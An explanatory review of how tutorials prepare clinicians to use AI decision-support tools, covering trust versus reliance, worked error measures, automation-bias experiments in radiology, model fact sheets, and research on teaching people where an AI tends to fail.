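# Tutorials that prepare clinicians to use an AI tool: what they teach, and what studies have found

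## What a tutorial is meant to achieve before a clinician uses AI advice

In medicine, onboarding is the introduction a clinician receives to an artificial intelligence (AI) tool before using its advice on patients. It can be a slide deck, a set of practice cases or a course lasting many hours. Most of these tools are decision support software, which advises clinicians but leaves the final decision to them. Some mark suspicious areas on a scan, some estimate a patient's risk of a condition such as sepsis, and some suggest diagnoses in ordinary prose.

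Suppose a hospital buys a tool that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. A radiologist opens a film and finds a coloured box over the top of the left lung, with the number 0.72 beside it. She sees nothing wrong there herself. To decide whether to look again, order a further scan or ignore the box, she needs facts that the film doesn't show. The number may or may not be a probability. The developers may have trained the tool on films of patients standing up, while this patient was lying in bed. Their reference standard (the answers they used to train and test the tool) may have come from later CT scans, or only from another radiologist's opinion of the same film. If the tool had drawn no box, the lung might have been healthy, or the film might have been of a kind that the tool handles badly.

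A tutorial gives clinicians facts about an AI tool in advance, when no patient is waiting. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how a team at Google wrote one for a prostate cancer tool. The team wanted pathologists to start their first case with a suitable mental model of the tool and a strategy for using it.

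### Understanding, trust and reliance

A mental model is a user's understanding of what a system can do, how it behaves and where it fails. A radiologist who knows that the tool mistakes skin folds for collapsed lungs has a better mental model than a colleague who knows only its overall accuracy.

Trust is a user's stated confidence in a system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is whether the user actually follows the system's advice. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it, is a common cause of over-reliance.

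People often treat trust and reliance as one thing, and a good deal of research has measured trust in the hope of learning about reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and argue that the inference fails. A person may trust a system highly because it tends to agree with them. Another may distrust it and have to use it anyway. Counting how often people follow the advice does not settle the matter either, because someone who accepts every output of an accurate system will score well without having judged anything. (Their evidence comes mostly from outside medicine: in 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were novices.)

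A German experiment measured doctors' reliance on AI more carefully, by separating their responses to correct and incorrect advice. Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify pictures of skin lesions as benign or malignant, showed them AI advice, and let them answer again. Accuracy rose by about one percentage point. When a dermatologist's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, the dermatologist took the advice in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). When the first answer was right and the advice was wrong, the dermatologist kept that answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%). A tutorial that only raised their trust might have led them to accept more of the good advice, but also more of the bad.

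A tutorial consists largely of facts about the tool, so it most directly affects the clinician's mental model. To make better decisions, the radiologist also has to recognise when a film is one of the difficult kind and weigh the tool's record on such films against her own. Cai and colleagues found that pathologists could not turn standard performance figures into a plan for using the tool, partly because they did not know how often they themselves made errors on the same types of case.

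The little evidence available suggests that knowing more about an AI tool, trusting it and using it well are only loosely connected. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI advice. An educational intervention left trust unchanged in one study, while showing clinicians the tool's performance figures raised it in another. Knowing more about AI made no difference to clinicians' decisions in one study and was associated with worse decisions in another. Each finding comes from a single study and is weak evidence, but together they do not justify assuming that better-informed clinicians will trust a tool more or use it better.

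### The error measures, worked through

Nearly every tutorial includes figures on how often the tool is wrong, which are easy to misread. For example, suppose a tool is used on 1,000 patients, of whom 50 are ill. It raises an alarm for 90% of the ill patients (its sensitivity) and no alarm for 90% of the healthy ones (its specificity). That produces 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so only about a third of the alarms are correct.

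| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 45 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Healthy | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The tool correctly classifies 45 ill patients and 855 healthy ones, so its accuracy is 90% (900 of 1,000). Yet only 45 of its 140 alarms are correct. This share, 32%, is its precision, which medical papers usually call the positive predictive value. A clinician who treats every alarm as a diagnosis will be wrong about two times in three. Precision is low because healthy patients outnumber ill ones by nineteen to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are ill patients. The absence of an alarm is far more reliable, since 855 of the 860 patients without one (99.4%) are healthy.

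The F1-score combines precision with sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall. It is their harmonic mean, an average that stays close to the lower of the two numbers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.32 × 0.90 ÷ (0.32 + 0.90) ≈ 0.47

So a vendor could truthfully describe this tool as 90% accurate or as having an F1-score of 0.47. The accuracy is high mainly because it includes the 855 healthy patients whom the tool correctly did not flag, and the F1-score leaves them out. A program that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate on this group, but it would find no sick patients and its F1-score would be zero.

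The figures also depend on where the tool is used. In a specialist clinic where 500 of 1,000 patients are ill, the same sensitivity and specificity give 450 true alarms and 50 false ones, so precision and the F1-score are both 90%. A clinician who learned to trust the alarms in that clinic would need to trust them less on a general ward.

Developers can usually reduce false positives by accepting more false negatives, or the reverse. In *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) described the choice to health professionals roughly as favouring precision to reduce false positives, recall to reduce false negatives, or the F1-score to limit both. The F1-score weighs precision and recall equally, which may not suit a clinic where a missed cancer does far more harm than an unneeded scan. A tutorial also has to define a "positive", because it need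 not be a disease. In the tool that Lee and colleagues presented, which assessed stroke patients' exercises, a positive was an incorrectly performed movement.

Real tools can do much worse than the invented one. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes how hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases (sensitivity 33%), and about 88 in every 100 alerts were false (precision 12%). Its specificity was 83%. Clinicians had used the model without recognising how poorly it performed. Sánchez points out that they see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge error rates across a population. A tutorial can tell them those rates only if someone has measured them.

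### What wrong advice does to clinicians

Clinicians who know that an AI tool makes mistakes may still follow a particular wrong suggestion. The best-known demonstration is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for classifying breast images, which helps doctors decide the next step in care. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were deliberately wrong.

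| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the AI's suggestion was right. Experience made a visible difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even the very experienced readers got fewer than half of those mammograms right. A hospital that observed its staff only when the tool worked well would learn little about who could catch its mistakes.

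The ten opening cases matter for tutorial design because they worked as a short practice session in which the system was never wrong, much like a demonstration built from a vendor's best examples. Sánchez describes their purpose as establishing the system's credibility. Dratsch and colleagues did not run a second group whose practice cases included errors, so it is unknown how much of the later deference to the system came from the error-free start.

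The percentages do not apply to clinics. In the main set, 30 per cent of the suggestions were wrong, which Sánchez says is far above the rate for systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the readings. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers also acknowledged that they did not compare these readings with readings made without AI. The radiologists might have misread some of the 12 mammograms even without it.

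*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing comparison between reading with and without AI, using a commercial tool instead of a simulated one. Ten readers from the British national breast screening programme judged 60 cases unaided, then judged the same cases with AI support six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the tool had failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. On 14 cases where the tool had marked something harmless, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The study was small and its test set deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that clinicians may take the absence of a mark as reassurance, a danger that a lesson only about false alarms would not cover.

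An AI tool's false alarms sway some readers. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a 2025 study with nine readers, found that inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable when they worked alone, but only 7 of 30 when the software had marked a false finding. The very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable in both conditions.

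Readers do not always defer to AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* examines screening in which a second reader checks a first opinion from either AI or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from AI. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found.

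The broadest evidence comes from the review by Jackson and colleagues, which covered studies published between June 2013 and May 2025 that had at least 30 clinicians making decisions. The Dratsch experiment had only 27 radiologists, so the review is a separate line of evidence. It also found that incorrect advice made clinicians perform worse, in nine of the ten relevant studies. However, some studies found that clinicians agreed with wrong advice less often than with right advice, and felt less sure of their decisions after receiving wrong advice. Two found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice. Explaining the tool's output did not reliably help, since in three studies explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

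Jackson and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop trying to raise trust in general and aim for "appropriate trust", meaning that clinicians accept only the advice that merits it. In practice, this is close to appropriate reliance. Their evidence has gaps that matter for tutorials. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings, only one followed clinicians' decisions over time, and none gave clinicians feedback on how well they were using the tool.

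Dratsch proposed training as one remedy. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, lists suggested safeguards such as showing users how confident the system is, making them feel accountable for their own decisions, and teaching them how the system reasons. The experiment did not test any of these safeguards.

### Three outcomes for judging a tutorial

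Studies of tutorials use similar names for different measures. A tutorial can do well on one measure and poorly on another, so three outcomes need to be considered separately.

Understanding is the quality of the clinician's mental model of the tool. Researchers can test it by asking clinicians to explain a false negative or predict the tool's output for a new patient. Clinicians' reports that they understood the material are weaker evidence, because people can feel they understand a system but still predict its output badly.

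A readiness judgement is a clinician's decision on whether a tool is good enough for a given use in a given place. Lee and colleagues posed a similar question when they asked health professionals what level of performance they would require before considering the tool. A sound judgement draws on the arithmetic above and on local knowledge of how many patients on the ward have the disease, how a false alarm affects patients, and how well the staff manage without the tool. A clinician may properly decide against using a tool, so a tutorial that leaves clinicians less willing to adopt one has not necessarily failed.

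Behaviour is what clinicians do with the advice in each case. To measure it, researchers need cases with known answers and a mixture of right and wrong advice. If all the advice were wrong, they could not distinguish clinicians who judged it well from those who ignored the tool entirely. Preferably, they also record each clinician's own answer before showing the advice. To attribute any change to a tutorial, they need a comparison group that did not take it.

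## What clinicians asked to be told: interviews and fact sheets from 2019 onward

A team at Google asked 21 pathologists, the doctors who diagnose disease from tissue samples, what they would want to know about an AI tool before working with it (*Hello AI*, Cai et al., 2019). The tool graded prostate cancer, and the team interviewed the pathologists before, during and after showing them its predictions.

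The pathologists wanted to know in advance how the tool behaved in general, including what it did well and badly, whose medical standards it reflected, and what its developers had built it to do. These requests went well beyond asking why the tool had marked a particular patch of tissue.

Pathologists give prostate tumours a pattern number, usually from 3 to 5, according to how abnormal the glands look. A tumour made up entirely of pattern 3 is a "3+3" and belongs to grade group 1, the least severe. One that is mostly pattern 3 with some pattern 4 is a "3+4" and belongs to grade group 2. Doctors often monitor a grade group 1 cancer without treating it, but are more willing to treat grade group 2. Pathologists frequently disagree about which grade group a tumour belongs to.

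### How each fact could change a diagnosis

If a pathologist is leaning towards 3+4 and the tool's grade is 3+3, what she should do next depends on several facts about the tool.

The pathologists wanted figures for the tool's overall performance and for the cases that people find hard, such as crushed tissue or the cribriform pattern, in which the tumour is full of small holes. Cribriform tumour counts as pattern 4. If the tool often under-grades it, and this biopsy seems to contain some, the tool's grade of 3+3 deserves little weight.

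They also asked what information the tool uses. Google's tool used only the image. Earlier hormone treatment can make prostate tissue look more aggressive than it is, so a pathologist who has read the patient's history may have good reason to overrule a high grade from the tool.

The tool's "medical point of view" meant whose grades it had learned from and whether it tended to grade high or low. A 3+3 from a tool that usually grades high is strong evidence against 3+4, but the same grade from a tool that usually grades low is much weaker evidence. The source of the grades matters because specialists in urological pathology and general pathologists may grade the same tissue differently. In a later trial of the tool, one participant wrote that they might have been "more apt to ignore the model" if they had not known how well it agreed with the specialists.

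The tool's design objective affects how to interpret both marked and unmarked areas. If the developers tuned it to miss as little tumour as possible, a pathologist can treat a marked patch as a prompt to look again and be somewhat more reassured by an unmarked one. The pathologists also wanted to know whether the developers had optimised the tool to work alone or alongside a person, and whether they had designed it to compensate for common human errors.

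Some errors typical of AI would surprise a human expert. The tool might divide a single gland down the middle and label one half cancerous and the other healthy, which no pathologist would do. Clinicians who have never heard of this might conclude that the tool is useless. If they know that it matches visual patterns and has learned no biology, they can ignore the odd boundary and still examine the gland.

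All of this is plausible, but interviews can only show what pathologists want. The 2019 study had no comparison group, so it could not show which facts improve diagnoses.

### The comparison with a colleague

The pathologists compared the information they wanted to what they know about colleagues whose second opinions they seek. According to Winter and Wilcox, they cared about a colleague's medical standards and how compatible these were with their own habits of diagnosis. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms during Medical Decision-Making* (2019), which involved three pathologists, found that pathologists often look for similar images, ask an expert or request further tests when they are unsure. Over the years, a pathologist learns that one colleague grades severely and another is good with rare tumours, and reads their opinions accordingly. Pathologists have no such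 history with a new AI tool, and onboarding is partly an attempt to make up for that.

Comparing the AI to a colleague leaves open how much weight its opinion deserves. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a 2025 interview study about melanoma detection, some experienced clinicians also described using AI as they would a colleague when they could not decide. But they disagreed about whether that colleague was an expert, a peer or someone less skilled. One general practitioner called it "swarm intelligence", while another clinician described using the AI and then second-guessing themselves. The analogy also fails for mistakes like the divided gland, because knowing how colleagues err doesn't prepare clinicians for them.

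### What the developers found out by writing the tutorial

When the Google team tried to answer the pathologists' requests, it found that much of the information did not exist. Cai and colleagues (2021) describe how this changed both the tool and the tutorial.

To turn precision and recall into usable advice, the team needed to know how pathologists' errors compared with the tool's. Engineers had already begun comparing the model with general pathologists to measure its efficacy, and found it particularly useful for telling grade group 1 from grade group 2. The team then extended the analysis to over-grading and under-grading, and concluded that the tool could help pathologists avoid grading a group 1 cancer as group 2.

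Even then, accuracy figures were awkward to use. Accuracy measures how often a grade matches the reference standard, but a pathologist at the microscope has only her own first impression. The pathologists therefore wanted to know, when they thought a case was grade group 2, how likely they were to be over-grading and how likely the tool was to be. This differs from accuracy much as precision differs from sensitivity. The tutorial advised that a pathologist who is unsure between groups 1 and 2 should consider the tool's suggestion of group 1 carefully before settling on group 2.

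Pathologists asked how the tool performed on crushed tissue and other special cases. The team could not calculate this because the experts who labelled the training images had recorded cancer grades but not these subtypes. More labelling would take a lot of expert time, so the team put it off. When the model later stopped improving, the team collected subtype labels to find out where it was failing. They then used the same labels to give pathologists the performance figures in the tutorial.

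Engineers who had worked on different parts of the tool each knew some of its odd errors, but nobody had kept a central list. Engineers also found it hard to judge what a doctor would need to know. The team drew up a questionnaire to help other developers write tutorials, and one engineer answered a question about a model's inputs with "images and metadata". The team reworded the question to ask which inputs a doctor would normally consider but the model did not receive. The engineer then mentioned, among other things, that the developers had not trained the model on how the disease progressed over time.

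The pathologists' reactions also changed the design objective. They minded missed tumours far more than false alarms, because they expected to catch false alarms on review, but nothing would draw their attention to a tumour the tool had missed. The team retuned the model to miss fewer tumours and collected more examples of tissue that pathologists found tricky. Because the team learned these things after partly building the model, it had to relabel data and repeat evaluations. Cai and colleagues suggest drafting onboarding materials much earlier, even before a model exists.

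In an eight-week trial of the tool, 20 pathologists received the finished tutorial slides and a short reminder each week. AI assistance brought their grading closer to that of specialists and shortened their review time. But they all received the tutorial, so the trial cannot separate the tutorial's effect from the tool's.

Seventeen participants later answered questions about the tutorial. Many called the advice on grade groups 1 and 2 its most useful part, yet only nine mentioned it when asked what they remembered. With the tool, those nine graded 78% of cases correctly, against 72% for the other eight. Without the tool, the figures were 71% and 69%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The results with the tool are encouraging, but the team looked for the pattern only after the trial had ended. Perhaps the more attentive pathologists both remembered the advice and made better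 use of the tool. The advice also always favoured the tool's grade, and Cai and colleagues did not report how often participants accepted that grade when it was wrong.

### Model cards and Model Facts labels

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a page or two of essential facts that accompanies a trained model. It has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Model cards mainly serve communication among developers. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* that the cards give little practical guidance for using AI in a clinic.

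A group at Duke University designed an alternative for clinicians, the "Model Facts" label. *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) traces the label to a question from a planning meeting. A team had built a model to estimate, on admission, a patient's risk of dying in hospital. The plan was to use it to start early conversations about the goals of care and to involve palliative care. Then someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

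A model's predictions can be accurate for the patients in its data and still be dangerous as a guide to treatment. A team at Microsoft Research described an earlier model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk. These patients did die less often, but only because hospitals had been sending them to intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who needed less treatment could have withdrawn the care that kept them alive.

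The Model Facts label fits on one page and has seven main sections.

| Section | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Model name, locale and version | Identifies the model and the place where clinicians are using it |
| Summary | Describes the model briefly |
| Mechanism of risk score calculation | Explains how the model arrives at its score |
| Validation and performance | Gives test results, including results for local patients |
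| Uses and directions | Sets out the task and the patients for whom it is suitable |
| Warnings | Lists uses to avoid |
| Other information | Links to publications and further details |

Sendak and colleagues filled in an example label for a sepsis model. They warn clinicians not to use the model outside the settings where it has been evaluated, after a patient's first episode of sepsis, or in intensive care without further evaluation. They also warn hospitals not to use it to assign treatment automatically. A hospital that adopts the model in a new setting needs a new label with its own performance figures, because performance can change with the setting, as an alarm's precision does between a specialist clinic and a general ward.

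Sendak and colleagues are also sceptical of the area under the curve (AUC), the figure that developers quote most often. The AUC is the probability that the model will give a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. The AUC doesn't account for how common the condition is, and a model can rank patients well while overstating everyone's risk. Sendak and colleagues say it gives clinicians no guidance on how to respond to an alert.

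The idea of the label has lasted. Duke's innovation institute reported in *Accelerating health system innovation* (2023) that it makes such sheets for its machine learning projects, and a 2026 review, *Digital pathology and artificial intelligence in breast and gynecologic oncology*, recommends similar ones to pathologists. Evidence that the label works is harder to find. Sendak and colleagues wrote that its structure needed rigorous testing and was not ready for immediate adoption. Several randomised trials had already tested one of the examples they drew on, the "Drug Facts" box that summarises a medicine's benefits and harms.

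Mingels and colleagues interviewed eight Dutch clinicians and eight AI experts and showed them a model card, a Model Facts label and the TRIPOD-AI checklist for academic papers, all completed for the same model. The participants thought that none of the three was sufficient alone. The clinicians most wanted to know which patients the training data came from, so that they could judge whether their own patient belonged to that population. They found the AUC hard to understand and the warnings too vague. They preferred short summaries inside their usual software, with more detail for those who wanted it. The participants gave their opinions of the documents but did not use them to make clinical decisions.

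### Testing whether more information helps

Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, ran an experiment on the amount of information. Between May 2023 and January 2024, they surveyed 420 American physicians in family and internal medicine using a SMART vignette, a short invented case presented in a "sequential multiple-assignment randomized trial". The survey software delivered the case in three stages and randomised each physician again at every stage, weighting the odds to keep the groups balanced.

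At the first stage, the physician read about a 33-year-old woman with symptoms of either depression, for which she might need an antidepressant, or ADHD, for which she might need a referral. The second stage introduced a fictional tool, MedAssist, in either five sentences or ten. Both versions explained how the hospital used the tool, how to operate it and which patient records it drew on. The longer version added where its developers had built and trained it, what data they had used, and its AUC. At the third stage, MedAssist either recommended treatment or did not.

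The physicians used a five-point scale to rate their agreement with a series of statements. The table shows how much the longer description and previous exposure to AI shifted the three main ratings. The p-values are corrected for the number of outcomes tested, and Kim and colleagues counted those below 0.05 as significant.

| Statement | Longer description | Previous exposure to AI |
|---|---|---|
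| I am confident in this decision | +0.14 (p = 0.072) | +0.04 (p = 0.303) |
| The MedAssist result improved my confidence in my final decision | −0.02 (p = 1.000) | +0.27 (p = 0.021) |
| MedAssist improved the care I could provide | +0.04 (p = 0.513) | +0.35 (p = 0.003) |

The longer description made no significant difference to any of them. Confidence in the decision differed by a seventh of a point on a five-point scale (p = 0.024 before the correction), so a small effect is possible, but one that size would hardly matter. Exploratory analyses found no effect on the physicians' views of using the tool in practice or on their clinical decisions. The extra information also did not help physicians who already knew something about AI more than it helped those who did not. In an earlier study by the same team, a slightly fuller description had made patients more comfortable with such a tool.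 Kim and colleagues suggest that physicians, who already face many alerts and records, may respond less readily to extra information.

This study is a useful check on the assumption that disclosure helps, but the disclosure it tested was limited. The five added sentences included the AUC, which Sendak and colleagues had already called unhelpful. They omitted the kinds of patient on whom MedAssist failed and when to prefer one's own judgement, which the Google pathologists had asked to know. Confidence is also a doubtful measure of success, because an honest description of a poor tool ought to reduce it, and the main analyses tested only for increases. The vignettes had no known right answer, so the study could not measure whether physicians relied on the tool appropriately. Only about 4% of the 10,000 physicians sampled took part before the survey closed.

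Kim and colleagues conclude from the results for previous exposure that physicians' education should include training in AI, which goes further than their data support. They counted physicians as exposed if they had used AI in research or practice, or said they were quite or extremely familiar with it. Nobody assigned these physicians to a course, and physicians who like AI may be more likely to seek it out. Exposed physicians did not express more trust in MedAssist itself.

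### Trust and agreement among heart specialists

Extra facts did little for physicians' confidence, but *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) offers some clues about what makes clinicians trust a tool. It reports interviews with 15 German professionals (twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist). Each saw a prototype that uses seven blood measurements to estimate whether a patient's heart failure is about to worsen sharply. All the participants considered the same patient and the same prediction, with three explanations: a chart of how much each measurement had contributed, a table of changes that would have altered the prediction, and a short rule.

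The interviewers asked how far each explanation helped participants recognise when to trust the predictions and when to be wary. On this question, eleven of the 15 commented positively on the chart, twelve on the table and seven on the rule. Participants seem to have favoured explanations partly for matching their own clinical reasoning. Ten said the chart matched their experience or their assessment of the case, but only four said this of the rule. One cardiologist noted that the chart gave the most weight to NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, as they would have expected. Others wanted more information before they could rely on the display, such as normal ranges for each measurement and the trend over time.

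Checking a tool's reasoning against medical knowledge is sensible and may expose an absurd prediction, but agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, as Raees and Papangelis warned about trust in general. Haas and colleagues had trained their model on 173 observations from a single hospital and considered it inadequate for clinical use, yet experienced cardiologists still found its explanations familiar and reasonable. The participants also saw only one patient, so they could not learn whether an equally reasonable chart could accompany a wrong prediction. For the finished system, the team plans an interactive tutorial, a printed guide and a self-assessment for cardiologists. These materials would need to include some of the model's mistakes to teach cardiologists when to be wary.

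## Lessons built from the system's own mistakes, 2019 to 2023

A tutorial can prepare clinicians for an AI tool's mistakes much better when those mistakes are concentrated in one kind of case. A tool that is 90% accurate might fail on almost every film taken at the bedside and get nearly all the rest right, or its mistakes might be scattered across all kinds of film. From 2019, computer scientists tested whether people can learn where a particular system fails, and then tried to produce the lessons automatically. Their participants were mostly paid workers recruited online, doing non-medical tasks.

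### Which mistakes people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the division between the cases a system gets right and those it gets wrong. They describe two properties that should make a boundary easy to learn. One is parsimony, meaning that a short rule describes the boundary. A tool that fails on young patients with low blood pressure has a more parsimonious boundary than one that also fails on old patients with high blood pressure. The other is a lack of randomness, meaning that the tool fails on every patient the rule describes and on nobody else. People should also learn faster when they see fewer features of each case, because fewer features could explain a mistake.

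To test this, Bansal and colleagues built a game in which workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, decided whether objects on a factory assembly line were defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommended an answer for each object. The worker could accept it or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and pressing the button paid nothing. The researchers had defined "defective" at random, so workers couldn't judge the objects by eye and could make money only by working out when Marvin was wrong.

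Workers got better at this with practice. One worker's Marvin failed on small circles. The worker first learned to reject its advice on small red circles, then wrongly accepted it on small blue ones, and needed about 45 objects to realise that colour was irrelevant. Workers earned less when the rule for when Marvin failed had two parts joined by "or", and generally earned less when the objects had more visible features.

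Randomness in Marvin's errors hurt workers' decisions the most. Workers still improved when Marvin failed on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and on no others. When it also failed on 15% of the objects outside the rule, the share of workers choosing the best action stayed close to half. The payments may partly explain this. Accepting advice outside the rule now earned one cent on average instead of four, so workers had little reason to keep trusting Marvin even where they should have.

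This is discouraging for medicine, where a tool rarely fails on every film of one kind and never on any other. The game was also easier to learn from than a clinic, because workers learned at once whether each decision was right. A radiologist may wait weeks to find out, or never find out. A tutorial can supply that feedback. The study was small, with 25 workers in each condition. Bansal and colleagues also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying, which may make learning look easier than it is. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes research comparing different patterns of AI error as scarce.

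Bansal and colleagues also conclude that if two models are about equally accurate, developers should choose the one whose mistakes are easier to predict. It may even be worth giving up a little accuracy for that predictability.

### Teaching by example

Marvin's users had to discover its weaknesses on their own, but Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, gave people a tutorial first. The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones. People do this badly, while the models were over 85% accurate. Some participants read a list of guidelines. Others judged ten reviews and then saw the correct answer, the model's answer and the words that had most influenced it. One of these words was "Chicago", because people who have never stayed at a hotel tend to name the city instead of describing particular places.

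After a tutorial, participants working without the model were about 60% accurate, a little better than people who had no tutorial. Their accuracy passed 70% when they also saw highlighted words as they judged each review. Tutorials based on a simple model helped more than those based on a complex but more accurate one, which fits Bansal's advice about giving up some accuracy. But Lai and colleagues were mainly teaching people to do the task as the model did it, which is a different skill from knowing when to overrule a model.

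In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) set out to teach people when to rely on an AI. Their method is based on a theory of memory in which people facing a new case recall similar ones and do what worked then. A good tutorial would therefore use a few cases that each represent a larger group, and help the learner see which other cases belong to that group.

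The task was to answer questions about passages from Wikipedia. The researchers first examined one of the best AI models for this and found only a few small groups of questions on which it failed. So they invented an AI that, across eleven topics, was always right on some and always wrong on others. This made the lessons easy to check, but it gave learners the clean, predictable kind of error that Bansal had found easiest.

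Each worker went through nine examples in the tutorial. For each one, the worker answered a question or handed it to the AI, and then saw the correct answer and the AI's answer. The tutorial next showed two similar examples that marked the limits of the group the question belonged to, along with the group's most characteristic words. Finally, the worker wrote a lesson, for example that the AI was good at questions about football. These notes stayed on the screen during a test of 15 further questions.

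The study had 150 participants in three groups of 50. One group took this tutorial, another took a simpler one, and the third took none. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how well their words matched those of the correct answer. The group that took this tutorial averaged 58.2 and the untaught group 57.6, so there was no overall gain. But untaught participants could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it, while taught participants had to decide from memory and their notes. The tutorial may have made up for that disadvantage, or it may have had little effect.

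Without looking at the test scores, the researchers assessed the lessons people wrote and judged that 25 of the 50 people had correctly described where the AI succeeded and failed. Another 14 had described the group too broadly or too narrowly or had focused on something else, such as the type of question, and 11 had written nothing relevant. The 25 with accurate lessons averaged 62.8 on the test, against 53.5 for the others. The comparison was not randomised, so careful workers might have both written better lessons and answered more questions correctly.

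Even the workers who understood the AI did not always act on what they knew, although the tool's failures in this study were very simple. They scored only 53.4 on the questions they handed over to it. If they had kept to topics on which they knew it was reliable, that score should have been close to 100. Mozannar and colleagues remark that people with accurate lessons often ignored their own advice.

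### How IntegrAI writes its lessons

Half the participants could not put the lesson into words, so the obvious next step was to write it for them. To do that, someone has to find the system's failures. The Google team had collected them by questioning its engineers. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), developers work out how a system performs on particular groups of cases and describe this to users. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces IntegrAI, a method that automates this work.

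The method starts by collecting people's decisions on the same kind of task with and without the AI. The unaided decisions show how well people do on their own, and the aided ones show when they tend to use the AI's answer. The developers also need the correct answers, and cases that the AI did not see in training, since the AI would look better than it is on cases it had already seen.

Next, a program converts each case into a long list of numbers, so that similar cases have similar numbers. It then looks for regions, which are groups of similar cases where people may be following the AI when they would do better alone, or ignoring it when it would have helped. In one set of tests, a region had to contain between 1% and 20% of all cases, and the same choice, either using the AI or ignoring it, had to be better in at least 80% of the region's cases. Without such limits, the program might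 return a few cases that form a pattern only by chance, or a group too mixed for a single piece of advice.

The program compares possible regions by their gain:

Gain = errors under the user's old habit − errors under the new rule

In an invented example, a hospital has 20 portable X-rays, taken at the bedside with a mobile machine. The AI is right on 10 of them, and a doctor working alone is right on 16. For a doctor who had always followed the AI, the rule "ignore the AI on portable films" would reduce errors from 10 to 4.

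The gain depends on the user's habit as well as on the AI, as a few variations show. For the last row, suppose the AI is right on 18 of 20 ordinary films and the doctor on 15.

| Films | Old habit | Errors under old habit | New rule | Errors under new rule | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable | Always follow the AI | 10 | Ignore it | 4 | 6 |
| Portable | Always ignore the AI | 4 | Ignore it | 4 | 0 |
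| Ordinary | Always ignore the AI | 5 | Follow it | 2 | 3 |

In the second row, the AI performs as poorly as in the first, but the lesson is useless because the doctor already ignores the AI. The AI's worst failures therefore don't always make the most useful lessons.

*Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) describes a test of an AI model for eye disease. Trainees who disagreed with the AI's top suggestion changed their decision 75.4% of the time, compared with 42.6% for experts. A lesson about when to ignore this AI would probably help the trainees more than the experts. Among the decisions that participants left unchanged, 19.5% were errors that the AI could have corrected, and only 3.5% were correct rejections of a wrong suggestion. Like the German dermatologists who rarely accepted good advice, these doctors might have benefited more from learning where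 the AI was strong than from learning when to ignore it.

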